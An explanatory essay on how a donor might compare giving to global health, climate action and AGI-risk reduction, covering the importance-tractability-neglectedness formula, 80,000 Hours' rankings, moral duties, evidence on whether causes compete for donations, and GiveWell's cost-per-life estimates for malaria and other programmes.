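# Charity, climate action or reducing the risk from AGI: how to compare them and choose

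## The choice, and the terms needed to make it

Cause prioritisation is the comparison of problem areas, such as global health, climate change and the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), to decide where further money or effort would do the most good. Anyone who gives to one cause rather than another makes this comparison, even if not deliberately. Explicit comparisons using numbers are recent and come mostly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, through evidence and argument, how to do the most good with given resources. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit from that movement, ranks the risk from advanced AI above both malaria and climate change.

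A donor might choose between a malaria charity, a clean-energy policy group and an AI safety group. A malaria charity, such as Malaria Consortium, supplies bednets or preventive medicine in places where the disease kills children, and a donor can find out roughly what her money buys. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* cites the charity evaluator GiveWell as evidence that some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. A clean-energy policy group employs people to draft and argue for laws that, for example, subsidize a young technology or speed up permits for power lines. The link between a donation and its result is less direct, but a success can have a very large effect. Solar panels, for instance, needed subsidies before they became cheaper than fossil fuels in many places. An AI safety group pays researchers to look for ways of testing and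 controlling AI systems, or analysts to work out rules for the companies that build them. Nobody can count the deaths such a group has averted, because the catastrophe it is trying to prevent has not happened.

People facing this choice differ in the resources and powers they have. A small donor can treat everyone else's spending as fixed. A foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars can use up the best openings in a small field, so it has to consider how much good its last million would do as well as its first. A government spends its citizens' money and can also change the law. A volunteer gives time, and the value of an hour depends heavily on who is volunteering.

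Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give and three free hours a week. At $3,000 a life, her money would save about three children through the malaria charity. If a policy analyst or a safety researcher costs an employer $150,000 a year, the same money would pay for about three and a half weeks of that person's work. Her free time adds up to 156 hours a year, or nearly four working weeks. If she has the skills, which she may well not, she could do slightly more of this work herself in a year than her money would buy.

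### Six terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system could replace an accountant, a chemist and a software engineer, and learn most other desk jobs, so a program that only plays chess doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold. AGI-risk work includes technical research, policy, advocacy and training new people for the field, all meant to lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe.

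An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours illustrates this by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only the people alive at the time, but vastly worse if we count everyone who might have lived afterwards. Only the second is an existential catastrophe. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also be one.

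The opportunity cost of a gift is the good that the best alternative use of the same money or time would have done. If the donor's best alternative is fighting malaria, the opportunity cost of giving $10,000 to AI research is about three children's lives. The marginal dollar is the next dollar given to a cause, on top of what it already receives. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass childhood immunisation. It works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pursue it so vigorously that a new donor may find little left to do.

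A gift's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If another donor would have bought the same bednets a month later, the gift brings the nets forward by a month and frees the other donor's money for something else. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths therefore has an expected value of ten deaths averted, which is higher than that of a project certain to prevent three. 80,000 Hours accordingly gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it, but grants that a risk-averse person may value the two differently.

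### From charities to causes

The comparison of causes grew out of the comparison of charities. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord showed one of its founders data on how much ill health various treatments prevented per dollar, in which the best treatment was about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. The original analysis contained mistakes that overstated the top result, but the leading treatments still led after correction. This suggested that whole problems might differ by even more. From 2009 onwards, the group's focus moved from poverty at home to global health, factory farming, and then future generations and the risks that threaten them, before settling on AI in 2016. *Cause Prioritization*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that some researchers had already compared options within areas, but that comparisons between areas had received very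 little attention. One reason is surely that no randomised trial can compare malaria with AI in the way it can compare two malaria drugs.

### The formula

The usual substitute for a trial is a formula with three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours calls the first two scale and solvability, and credits the formula to Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* writes the factors as ratios. The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical disease that causes 1 million DALYs a year. A DALY (disability-adjusted life year) is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The world spends $100 million a year fighting the disease, and doubling that would remove a tenth of the harm.

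| Factor | Ratio | Invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | 10,000 DALYs averted for each 1% solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | 0.1% solved for each 1% more resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollars | 1% more resources for each extra $1 million |

Multiplying the three ratios gives the good done per extra dollar, because "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. In the example, 10,000 × 0.1 gives 1,000 DALYs averted for each extra $1 million, or one for every $1,000, so the donor's $10,000 buys ten years of healthy life. If the world had already been spending $10 billion a year, with everything else unchanged, the same gift would have bought a tenth of a year.

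The figure of one DALY per $1,000 is an average over the whole doubling of resources. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling solves about as much of the problem as the one before. If so, the first dollars of the doubling do about 1.4 times as much good as the average dollar. The tractability figure is a larger source of uncertainty. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) suggests that a doubling might reduce the damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy, but solve only another 1% of the problem where progress is slow.

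To compare problems that share no common unit, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a tenfold difference, and adds the scores. It has reasonable confidence in a gap of four points (a hundredfold difference) and treats a gap of three points or fewer (up to about thirtyfold) as closer to a tie. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the organisation's assumptions in 2016 made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world. 80,000 Hours does not take its widest gaps, of ten thousandfold, literally, because a very high score may just be a mistake and work on a problem that looks minor can prove useful in unforeseen ways.

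### Where the formula misleads

The three factors are not independent. A disease may still be a large problem because hardly anyone pays to fight it, and it may be easy to reduce for the same reason, since nobody has yet used up the cheap remedies. Someone who scores the factors by feel can then count the same neglect three times. The ratios prevent this, but they require an estimate of what doubling the effort would achieve. Past programmes offer some guidance for malaria, but for AI safety the estimate is a judgement about research that nobody has done yet. Someone who can make this estimate well can often work out the effect of an extra dollar directly, without the formula. 80,000 Hours itself considers direct cost-effectiveness figures a sensible basis for comparison wherever they exist in a common unit.

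The comparison also depends heavily on how broadly each problem is defined. "Malaria" will look better than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of it. *ITN 201* (2025), a guide to the pitfalls of such estimates, warns against using a broad version of a problem to measure its importance and a narrow version to measure the money going in. This mistake is easy to make with AI risk. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on the alignment and control of AI at around 1,000, and its current problem list puts the number working to reduce the risks from AI at fewer than 10,000. Comparing the smaller number with the harm from every kind of AI risk could inflate the answer by as much as ten times. The choice of what to count as spending matters even more. On 80,000 Hours' figures, climate change receives six to ten times as much as pandemic prevention when only philanthropy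 is counted, and more than 160 times as much when all spending is counted.

A problem that receives plenty of funding can still have a neglected solution. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023), by Linsefors and Amber Dawn, proposes that donors measure how neglected a solution is rather than how neglected the problem is. Its best example is nuclear war, where prevention receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year but research on growing food without sunlight afterwards receives very little. It also names rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, but a commenter pointed out that almost no other area of climate philanthropy has as much money as natural solutions of that kind. Impressions of neglect therefore need checking against actual budgets. Another commenter points out that when many capable people work on a problem and all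 pass over one solution, they may have had a reason.

Segall and Margetts press the argument harder in *Climate stabilization* (2026). They want governments to study and prepare rules for ways of holding back the collapse of ice sheets and ocean currents, such as blocking warm water from reaching glaciers or reflecting a little sunlight back into space. They estimate that governance and advocacy in this field receive under $15 million a year worldwide, compared with expected losses in the trillions. Both men manage Climate Hub, a small non-profit that advocates such work, and they declare the interest. If the $15 million figure is right, they make a good case that the field is neglected. But the size of the expected losses doesn't establish tractability, the share of those losses that a few more advocates could avert, and *ITN 201* lists over-optimism about that share among its pitfalls.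 Still, the example shows that a climate gift could compete even if climate change as a whole has plenty of money. The relevant comparison for a donor is between the best project she can find in each cause.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks the causes

The best-known product of this reasoning is the list of problems that 80,000 Hours keeps for people choosing a career. In March 2026, the top problem was AI systems gaining power while their goals conflict with human values, followed by small groups using AI to seize power, and then catastrophic pandemics. Global health was well below these, after great-power war, factory farming and the suffering of wild animals, and climate change came directly after global health. AI has held the top place since 2016. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) moved climate change out of the most pressing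 group and put it alongside global health. Still, its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) calls even the problems near the bottom hugely more pressing than most of what people work on.

The reasons for this ranking follow the formula. AI could cause several disasters, some as bad as extinction. It is advancing fast enough that they might come soon, and few people work on preventing them. 80,000 Hours adds that AI may change every other problem on the list. It expects climate change to do severe damage, worst for the poorest, with a likely 2–3°C of warming. But it finds nothing in the main UN scientific assessment to suggest that civilisation would end, and notes that the problem already attracts a lot of money. Segall and Margetts object that analyses of this kind have examined each danger separately, although ice sheets, ocean currents and food supplies could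 fail at the same time. In global health, the harm is large and certain, with around 10 million people dying each year from illnesses that are very cheap to prevent or manage. Global health ranks lower because it does not threaten the whole future.

80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its ranking of problems is wrong somewhere, and it stopped investigating problems unconnected with AI in April 2025, so the places of health and climate rest on old research. It also names the main assumptions behind the ranking: that AGI may come soon and change nearly everything, that existential risks deserve special weight, that future generations count, and that uncertain bets are acceptable if their expected value is high. Without all of these assumptions, AI stands out less, while factory farming and global health rise. If the donor also sets aside the interests of animals, global health might come first.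 Even without concern for distant generations, 80,000 Hours thinks AI and engineered pandemics would plausibly still lead if AGI arrives by 2030 and transforms the world, because they endanger people alive today. A sceptic about AI risk who argues only against longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, therefore leaves much of the case for reducing that risk unanswered.

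The list is career advice, but it applies better to the donor's money than to her time. 80,000 Hours says that a job that suits someone may give her 100 times the impact of one that doesn't, enough to justify working on a lower-ranked problem. Her three hours a week may therefore do more for a climate group that needs her skills than for an AI group that doesn't. The value of her $10,000 doesn't depend on her skills, so she can give it to a laboratory whose field she knows nothing about.

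## Which money, time and duties can be traded off

A ranking of causes is only useful to the donor if she ought to weigh them against each other in the first place. The case for doing so rests on opportunity cost and has four premises:

1. A dollar or an hour that goes to one cause cannot also go to another.
2. The alternatives differ in how much good they do, and she can find out something about the difference.
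3. If one alternative does more good at the same cost to her, she has a reason to choose it.
4. Nothing else, such as a debt or a promise, has already settled where the money must go.

If all four premises hold, the good she passes up is a real loss, even though she never sees it, so she should compare the causes before she gives. The premises don't settle which cause is best or how long she should spend finding out. Large funders face the same kind of loss on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving has put more than $580 million into AI safety, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* (2025). At $3,000 a life, that sum would save about 190,000 children from malaria if the price held at that scale, which it may not. Anyone who defends the grants as the best use of the money has to believe they are worth more than saving those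 children.

Few people dispute this reasoning when the choice is between two malaria charities. When the choice is between causes, critics dispute nearly every step.

### What people owe

In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome separates duties of justice from duties of goodness. We owe justice to particular people, who have a right to it. Duties of goodness are duties to improve the world, and we don't wrong one stranger by helping another instead. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for his organs, even to save five others, because the patient has a right not to be killed.

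Broome argues that the ordinary emissions of someone in a rich country are unjust because they do serious harm, she gains from them, she doesn't compensate the victims, and she could easily stop. He estimates, very roughly, that one such person's lifetime emissions destroy more than six months of healthy life in total. She must therefore bring her net emissions to zero by cutting them and offsetting the rest, which means paying someone else to prevent or absorb an equal amount. On this view, she may not give the money to a malaria charity instead of offsetting, even though Broome thinks it would do more good in health.

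A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will find it perverse to protect strangers from a small loss of healthy life when the same money could help to save a child. Broome answers that nobody may impose that loss on those strangers to rescue the child. They disagree about whether harming people is worse than failing to help them, and more data on charities won't settle that.

The donor can act without settling this either, because her duty of justice ends once her net emissions are zero. The duty covers only a limited sum, which depends on the price of reliable offsets, and doesn't put climate change as a whole ahead of other causes. Anything she gives beyond that sum, such as a grant to a clean-energy policy group, is a matter of goodness, to be compared with giving to malaria or AI work. Duties of justice are also limited in time. Emissions change who meets whom and when,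 and so who is born. The people alive in 2150 will not be the people who would have lived in a cooler world, so it is hard to say that our emissions have made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Broome accepts that this weakens distant generations' claims of justice on us, though goodness still gives us reason to care about them.

Duties of justice can arise in the other causes too. An engineer who helps build a dangerous AI system owes something to the people she puts at risk. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued that rich countries help keep others poor through the trade rules and lending practices they uphold, so money for the global poor is partly compensation. Pogge's argument challenges the comparison more than Broome's does, because nobody has a good way to work out one citizen's share of that compensation. A donor who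 accepts it may conclude that she owes much of her $10,000 to the global poor before she compares any causes.

### Ties to people, places and causes

Some attachments carry duties. A mother who lets her child go hungry to feed two strangers' children wrongs her child, however cost-effective her choice is. Most attachments to charitable causes are weaker. Someone may give to the hospice that nursed her father, or to protect the river she swam in as a girl, but it wouldn't be unjust for her to give elsewhere.

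When Cari Tuna, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, began giving away most of the fortune her husband had made at Facebook, people often advised her to follow her passions. She considers that a valid approach but says, according to The Independent, that if all major donors took it, philanthropy would miss some of the biggest opportunities, especially to help the most disadvantaged. This seems right, because rich donors tend to form ties to the places and illnesses that rich people know, and few of them have lost a child to malaria. If everyone gave only from attachment, the same people would repeatedly go without help.

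The donor can still give to the hospice. People don't have to spend every spare dollar where it does most good, and a gift made out of gratitude is at least as easy to defend as a holiday. Her attachment is a reason for *her* to give to the hospice, but it isn't evidence that a donation there does more good than one spent on bednets, and she shouldn't use it to persuade anyone else.

### Values without a common scale

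Another objection is that no single scale can measure a child's life, a wetland and the survival of civilisation. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose the donor can't say whether restoring a wetland is better or worse than curing some number of people of a painful disease. If the two were equal, adding one more hectare of wetland would make restoration the better choice. If she still can't decide then, the two were not equal, and neither was better. Raz calls such options incommensurable.

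The test shows that some pairs have no ranking, but not that most pairs have none. A donor with vague values can still rank two options if the gap between them is wide enough. Suppose that $10,000 would either restore five hectares of wetland or avert 100 DALYs, and that she thinks a hectare is worth between one and ten DALYs but can't be more exact. The wetland is then worth between 5 and 50 DALYs, so the health programme is better at any weight she would accept. If the programme averted only 20 DALYs, she couldn't rank the two and could reasonably choose either.

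Malaria, heatwaves and a catastrophe caused by AI can all kill people, so much of the comparison can be made in deaths. The lack of a common unit is a serious problem where a gift protects something other than human welfare, such as a species, or where the harm is the loss of freedom under a permanent tyranny. Donors can't avoid this problem by refusing to compare, because they still have to send the money somewhere.

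### Whether causes compete for money

A donor with a fixed $10,000 to give must give less to one cause to give more to another, but a whole society's total giving may be able to grow. When an AI safety group raises $1 million, malaria charities lose money only if the group's supporters would otherwise have given it to them, rather than spending it on things like cars and holidays.

The best evidence comes from disasters, which suddenly increase the need for donations. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) tracked 4.5 million donations that 107,559 British donors made from charitable giving accounts to more than 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. In those years the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella body for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals. Donations to the committee and its members were nearly five times their usual level in the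 first five weeks after an appeal, and averaged about 70% above it over 20 weeks. Donations to other charities rose by 10% in the first five weeks, dipped below normal in the next five, and showed no net change over the full 20 weeks. They would have fallen by 4.5% if all the extra money had come from those charities. Total giving rose by almost 7%. Scharf and colleagues reported the same pattern in the version they published in 2022.

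Health charities were an exception in the 2017 results, with donations about 5% below normal over the 20 weeks. The account holders in the sample were also unusually generous, with just over half in the top tenth of British donors. People with less to spare may have a more rigid budget for charity.

American tax records show a similar pattern. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied 327 tornadoes that each killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. Households in the same state, but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, gave an extra $2.21 million for each death. The standard error is $1.09 million, so the true increase could be close to zero or above $4 million. Charities based where these donors lived showed no significant loss, and in an earlier working paper Deryugina and Marx ruled out losses above roughly 16 cents for every extra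 dollar given. But the data didn't allow them to test for losses at charities based in other states, so they could have missed losses at an overseas health charity with a distant head office.

Tornado deaths in another state generally produced no measurable rise in giving, even at similar distances. Deryugina and Marx suggest that media coverage or a greater affinity for people in one's own state may explain this. If affinity is the reason, some of the money people give out of attachment is extra giving that an impartial charity would never have received.

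Other studies have found that causes do compete for donations. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, while political donations fell by 18.8%. In many laboratory experiments, too, people who give more to one charity give less to others. In a 2019 review quoted by Deryugina and Marx, the economists Laura Gee and Jonathan Meer call the evidence on whether people have a fixed budget for altruism "decidedly mixed". Over the long run, American donations have stayed a fairly constant share of income, even though new causes have kept appearing.

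So a dramatic appeal can bring in new money for a few months, but giving as a share of income hardly changes over decades. AI safety groups and malaria charities ask for money every year, so the long-run pattern probably describes them better, though none of these studies tested appeals about AI. Competition is clearest inside a foundation that has already set its budget for the year, because every grant to one cause leaves less for the others.

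### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Causes may also compete for attention. Critics of AI-risk work say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. *Nature* made this criticism in a 2023 editorial, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

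*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction from AI leaves present harms unaddressed. According to this argument, such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for dangers that don't yet exist. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than talk of doom does, and that executives dominate policy in many industries, where they usually play risks down. As for legislation, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that measures against present harms and existential risks sometimes compete. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training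 data may do little against an existential risk.

One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The larger problem is with their examples, which show that politicians still act on present harms but don't show whether politicians would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated what AI could do. In the later studies, they also rated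 how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

On a five-point scale, the extinction stories raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 in the first study and showed no reliable change in the third. The only hint that the stories distracted people from immediate harms came from the second study, where those who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

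*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators. Reading five stories once is little exposure compared with years of headlines, and a survey can't show how a ministry or foundation spends its budget. The paper contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can overshadow documented harms.

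Research on climate change suggests that people can pay less attention to a problem without becoming less concerned about it. Psychologists have long suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new threat pushes out an old one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, tested this by surveying the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still in a fairly strict Covid-19 lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious they thought climate change was showed no significant change, and the fourth fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets that mentioned climate fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found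 that attention to climate change also fell in the United States, Italy and China as attention to Covid rose, but worry about climate change did not.

Some studies suggest that other crises reduce worry about the climate, but not every result fits. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that climate tweets expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of Covid, most strongly in 2020. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews earlier work in which concern about the climate seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during the economic crisis after 2008. It also cites a later experiment in which mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. Błaszczyk and Dyczek themselves surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians more than a year and a half into the full-scale Russian invasion. Just over half said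 that the war had changed their lives completely, yet nearly half of the sample were rather or very worried about extreme weather linked to climate change. Because this was a single survey, we can't tell whether they had worried more before the war.

On balance, a new threat seems to draw attention away from an old one more readily than it reduces concern about it. Parliamentary time and front pages are forms of attention, so the critics may be right about legislatures even if they are wrong about the public. If so, causes would still be worth comparing, but more carefully. If an AI campaign crowds out a law against deepfakes, that loss should count against the campaign. Technical research that never reaches the news would hardly have this effect.

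### Sorting the donor's budget

To sort her $10,000 and her three hours a week, the donor first asks who could fairly complain if she gave them nothing. She has promised $300 to a colleague's fundraising appeal, and if Broome is right, she must also offset this year's emissions. She could pay for the offsets from her household budget, as she would pay to repair a neighbour's fence she had broken, but she has nothing to spare beyond the $10,000. She therefore sets aside $1,000 of it for the promise and the offsets, and will correct the figure when she knows what reliable offsets cost.

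Next she asks what she would still give even if she learned that the money would do far more good elsewhere. She puts $1,000 towards the hospice, and one of her weekly hours towards reading with children at the local school. The hospice gift is about a third of the $3,000 it would take to save a child's life, and she decides to make it anyway. It is best to fix the amount given out of attachment before comparing causes, because a donor who dislikes the result can easily find a new attachment afterwards. Someone who funds an AI laboratory because the subject fascinates him is also giving out of attachment, and should count the gift that way.

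Governments can sort public money in a similar way. If a state owes compensation to a country that its emissions have harmed, ministers shouldn't present the payment as generosity or take it from the budget for vaccines.

The donor has $8,000 and two hours a week left, which she hasn't promised to anyone. She would move them between causes, or split them among several, if she had good evidence for doing so.

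## What a donation to health or animal charities achieves

Before the donor gives her remaining $8,000 to climate or AI-risk work, she needs to know what the money would achieve in global health, where the evidence is best. GiveWell publishes its calculations for that field, and its current estimates of the cost of saving a life are higher than the $3,000 that 80,000 Hours quotes.

The simplest measure is cost per death averted, the money a programme spends divided by the number of deaths it is estimated to prevent. This measure counts the death of a baby and the death of an old man equally, and ignores illness that doesn't kill. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) accounts for both age at death and illness. It adds the years of life lost to early death to the years lived in poor health, with each year of poor health weighted from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. GiveWell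 uses a weight of 0.237 for clubfoot in both feet, so 50 years of it amounts to about 12 DALYs. A child who dies at two instead of 65 loses 63 DALYs. If preventing that death costs $4,000, each DALY averted costs about $63.

### From a bednet to a life saved

In August 2025, GiveWell recommended a $9.6 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation to distribute insecticide-treated nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell (2026) sets out the estimate behind the grant.

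| Step | Best guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to reach one child under five | $24 | 400,000 children reached |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | about 300,000 more children protected |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | about 450,000 child-years of protection |
| Yearly death rate from malaria under five | 1.1% | about 5,000 deaths expected without the nets |
| Reduction in those deaths from nets | 50% | about 2,500 deaths averted |
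| Cost per under-five death averted | $9.6 million ÷ 2,500 | about $3,800 |

The $24 is several times the price of a net because a campaign supplies whole households, but the estimate assigns the full cost to the young children only. The grant pays only for delivering the nets, which an earlier grant bought. GiveWell assumes that a dollar spent on delivery does as much good as a dollar spent on nets.

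GiveWell then adjusts its estimate. It attributes 17% of the campaign's main benefits to the deaths that nets prevent among older people, and another 21% to the extra income that children who escape malaria may earn as adults. It raises the total value by 53% for other benefits, after allowing for downsides, then takes off 25% for factors particular to the charity and about 4% for the small chance that another funder would have paid. Counting older people lowers the cost per life, but the deductions raise it again to $3,700, close to the initial estimate.

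GiveWell also adjusts individual inputs when the evidence for them is weak. Poor security in Ituri limits inspections, so nets may go missing and the monitoring results may look too good. GiveWell deducts 15% for this, compared with 2% outside the DRC. It cut its estimate of how many people use their nets by another 15% because some surveys suggested that use in Ituri was unusually low.

From a 2018 review of net trials by Pryce and colleagues, GiveWell infers that a year of effective protection lowers a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24 to 56%, depending on the place. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a newer check. Congolese provinces distribute nets at different times, so GiveWell's researchers compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. They found that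 net campaigns significantly reduced malaria infections and child deaths. When GiveWell published this, it was still reviewing an outside researcher's replication and had not yet submitted the work for peer review.

In the same survey data, the share of children under one who slept under a net fell from more than 80% in the months after a campaign to about 50% after two years and about 20% after three.

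The death rate is the least certain input because the DRC has little direct data on what children die of. GiveWell sees a 50% chance that the rate in Ituri is between 0.44% and 1.8%. If everything else stayed the same, saving a life would cost over $9,000 at 0.44% and about $2,300 at 1.8%.

*Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, a critique of the 2021 version of the model, argues that the true cost of saving a life could be $20,000 or more. For the cost to be that high in Ituri, the nets would have to save fewer than a fifth of the lives GiveWell expects. That could happen if several inputs were too optimistic at once, but the survey results make it less likely. Still, GiveWell (2026) lists among its open questions why malaria has not declined despite more than $1 billion in GiveWell funding for prevention. This doesn't show that nets fail, since deaths might have risen without that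 money, but it is a good reason not to take the estimates literally.

### What the aid cuts changed

In 2025, the United States dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, and reduced its support for the Global Fund, the world's largest funder of malaria programmes. The Global Fund then cut its malaria budget for the DRC by 12%, or $35 million. GiveWell had deducted 15% from the value of the Ituri campaign for the chance that someone else would pay. It lowered that deduction to about 5%, which raised its estimate of the good done per dollar by about 12%. But the overall estimate still fell by about a sixth, because GiveWell became more pessimistic about security and net use. In February 2026, Global Fund staff told GiveWell that they might be able to keep their original commitments to Congolese net campaigns that year, so the shortage may be less severe than it first seemed.

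The cuts therefore barely changed the cost of saving a life in Ituri, but they left many more programmes without money. *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap* (Childs, 2026) describes one such case in northern Cameroon, where a medical charity's work had shrunk from 14 health centres to four health centres and a hospital. GiveWell gave the charity $1.9 million to replace a year of lost American funding, although fighting in the area ruled out the usual independent checks. By January 2026, GiveWell had given about $50 million towards a funding gap of tens of billions of dollars. According to a press release from The Life You Can Save (2026), an anti-poverty non-profit, global health funding is on course to fall from $80.3 billion to $36.2 billion by 2030, though that decline began after the pandemic and isn't all due to the 2025 cuts.

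GiveWell responded to the gap in Congolese funding with its largest grant so far, $276 million for 92 million nets. It expects the nets to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Only 46 million of the nets count as additional to those that would have been supplied anyway, partly because the Global Fund will now shift some of its money from buying nets to delivering them. The grant makes GiveWell the main funder of nets in the country, and GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) acknowledges that other funders could respond by giving less.

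### What $10,000 buys

Ituri has a very high death rate, so averages are a better guide for a donor who can't choose the province. On a page last updated in November 2025, GiveWell (2021) gives these costs for its four top charities, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. The last column shows what the donor's $10,000 would achieve at those costs.

| Charity and programme | Cost per person or net | Cost per life saved | $10,000 buys |
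|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A | $2 per child | $3,500 | 5,000 children supplied, 2.9 lives saved |
| Malaria Consortium, preventive medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | 1,400 children treated, 2.5 lives saved |
| New Incentives, payments for vaccination | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 | 68 more infants vaccinated, 2.2 lives saved |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | 1,700 nets, 1.8 lives saved |

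Her remaining $8,000 would save about two lives if she gave it to Malaria Consortium. Saving a life costs much more than treating a child because most of the children who take the medicine would have survived without it.

GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects it to save 86,000 lives (GiveWell, 2026). That is a similar cost per life, just under $5,000, even though not all of the money went to programmes that save lives.

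The donor shouldn't simply pick the lowest price in the table. Malaria Consortium's medicine cost about $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo, and her gift goes to whichever place needs money next. If she gives to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was about to fund, GiveWell can spend its money elsewhere, so her gift may in effect fund a different charity. She can reasonably expect to save a life for every $3,500 to $5,500, although GiveWell thinks the cost will rise as more money arrives.

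### A child, an adult or an income

Comparing saving a life with raising an income requires moral weights, which are numbers for how much each outcome matters. GiveWell (2025) gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability counts 2.3, and averting a death counts 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old. Counting only the years of life lost would give the newborn the highest value of the three.

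GiveWell (2023, updated September 2026) compares every programme with the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day. A little over $300 doubles such a person's consumption for a year. GiveWell currently funds programmes that do at least six times as much good per dollar as giving cash, and it estimates that the Ituri nets do 16 times as much.

Actual cash programmes do better than the benchmark. GiveDirectly sends one-off payments of about $1,000 to poor households in sub-Saharan Africa, so $10,000 would reach at most ten households. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) raised the estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness to three or four times the earlier figure, which was about equal to the benchmark. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* counts gains in nearby villages too, where the recipients' spending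 stimulates trade. By the new estimate, the Ituri nets do four to five times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash.

The moral weights are open to dispute. In early 2019, they came mainly from GiveWell's staff, who gave a child's death a weight of 48 and an adult's 85. GiveWell then paid the research group IDinsight to survey about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who cared more about saving lives relative to income than the staff did, and much more about young children relative to adults. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that a substantial share of those interviewed rejected the trade-off, choosing to save one more life however many people would otherwise receive cash. GiveWell later used a survey of about 70 large donors to set the finer differences between ages. GiveWell itself calls its approach unsatisfactory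 and commissioned new studies in 2025.

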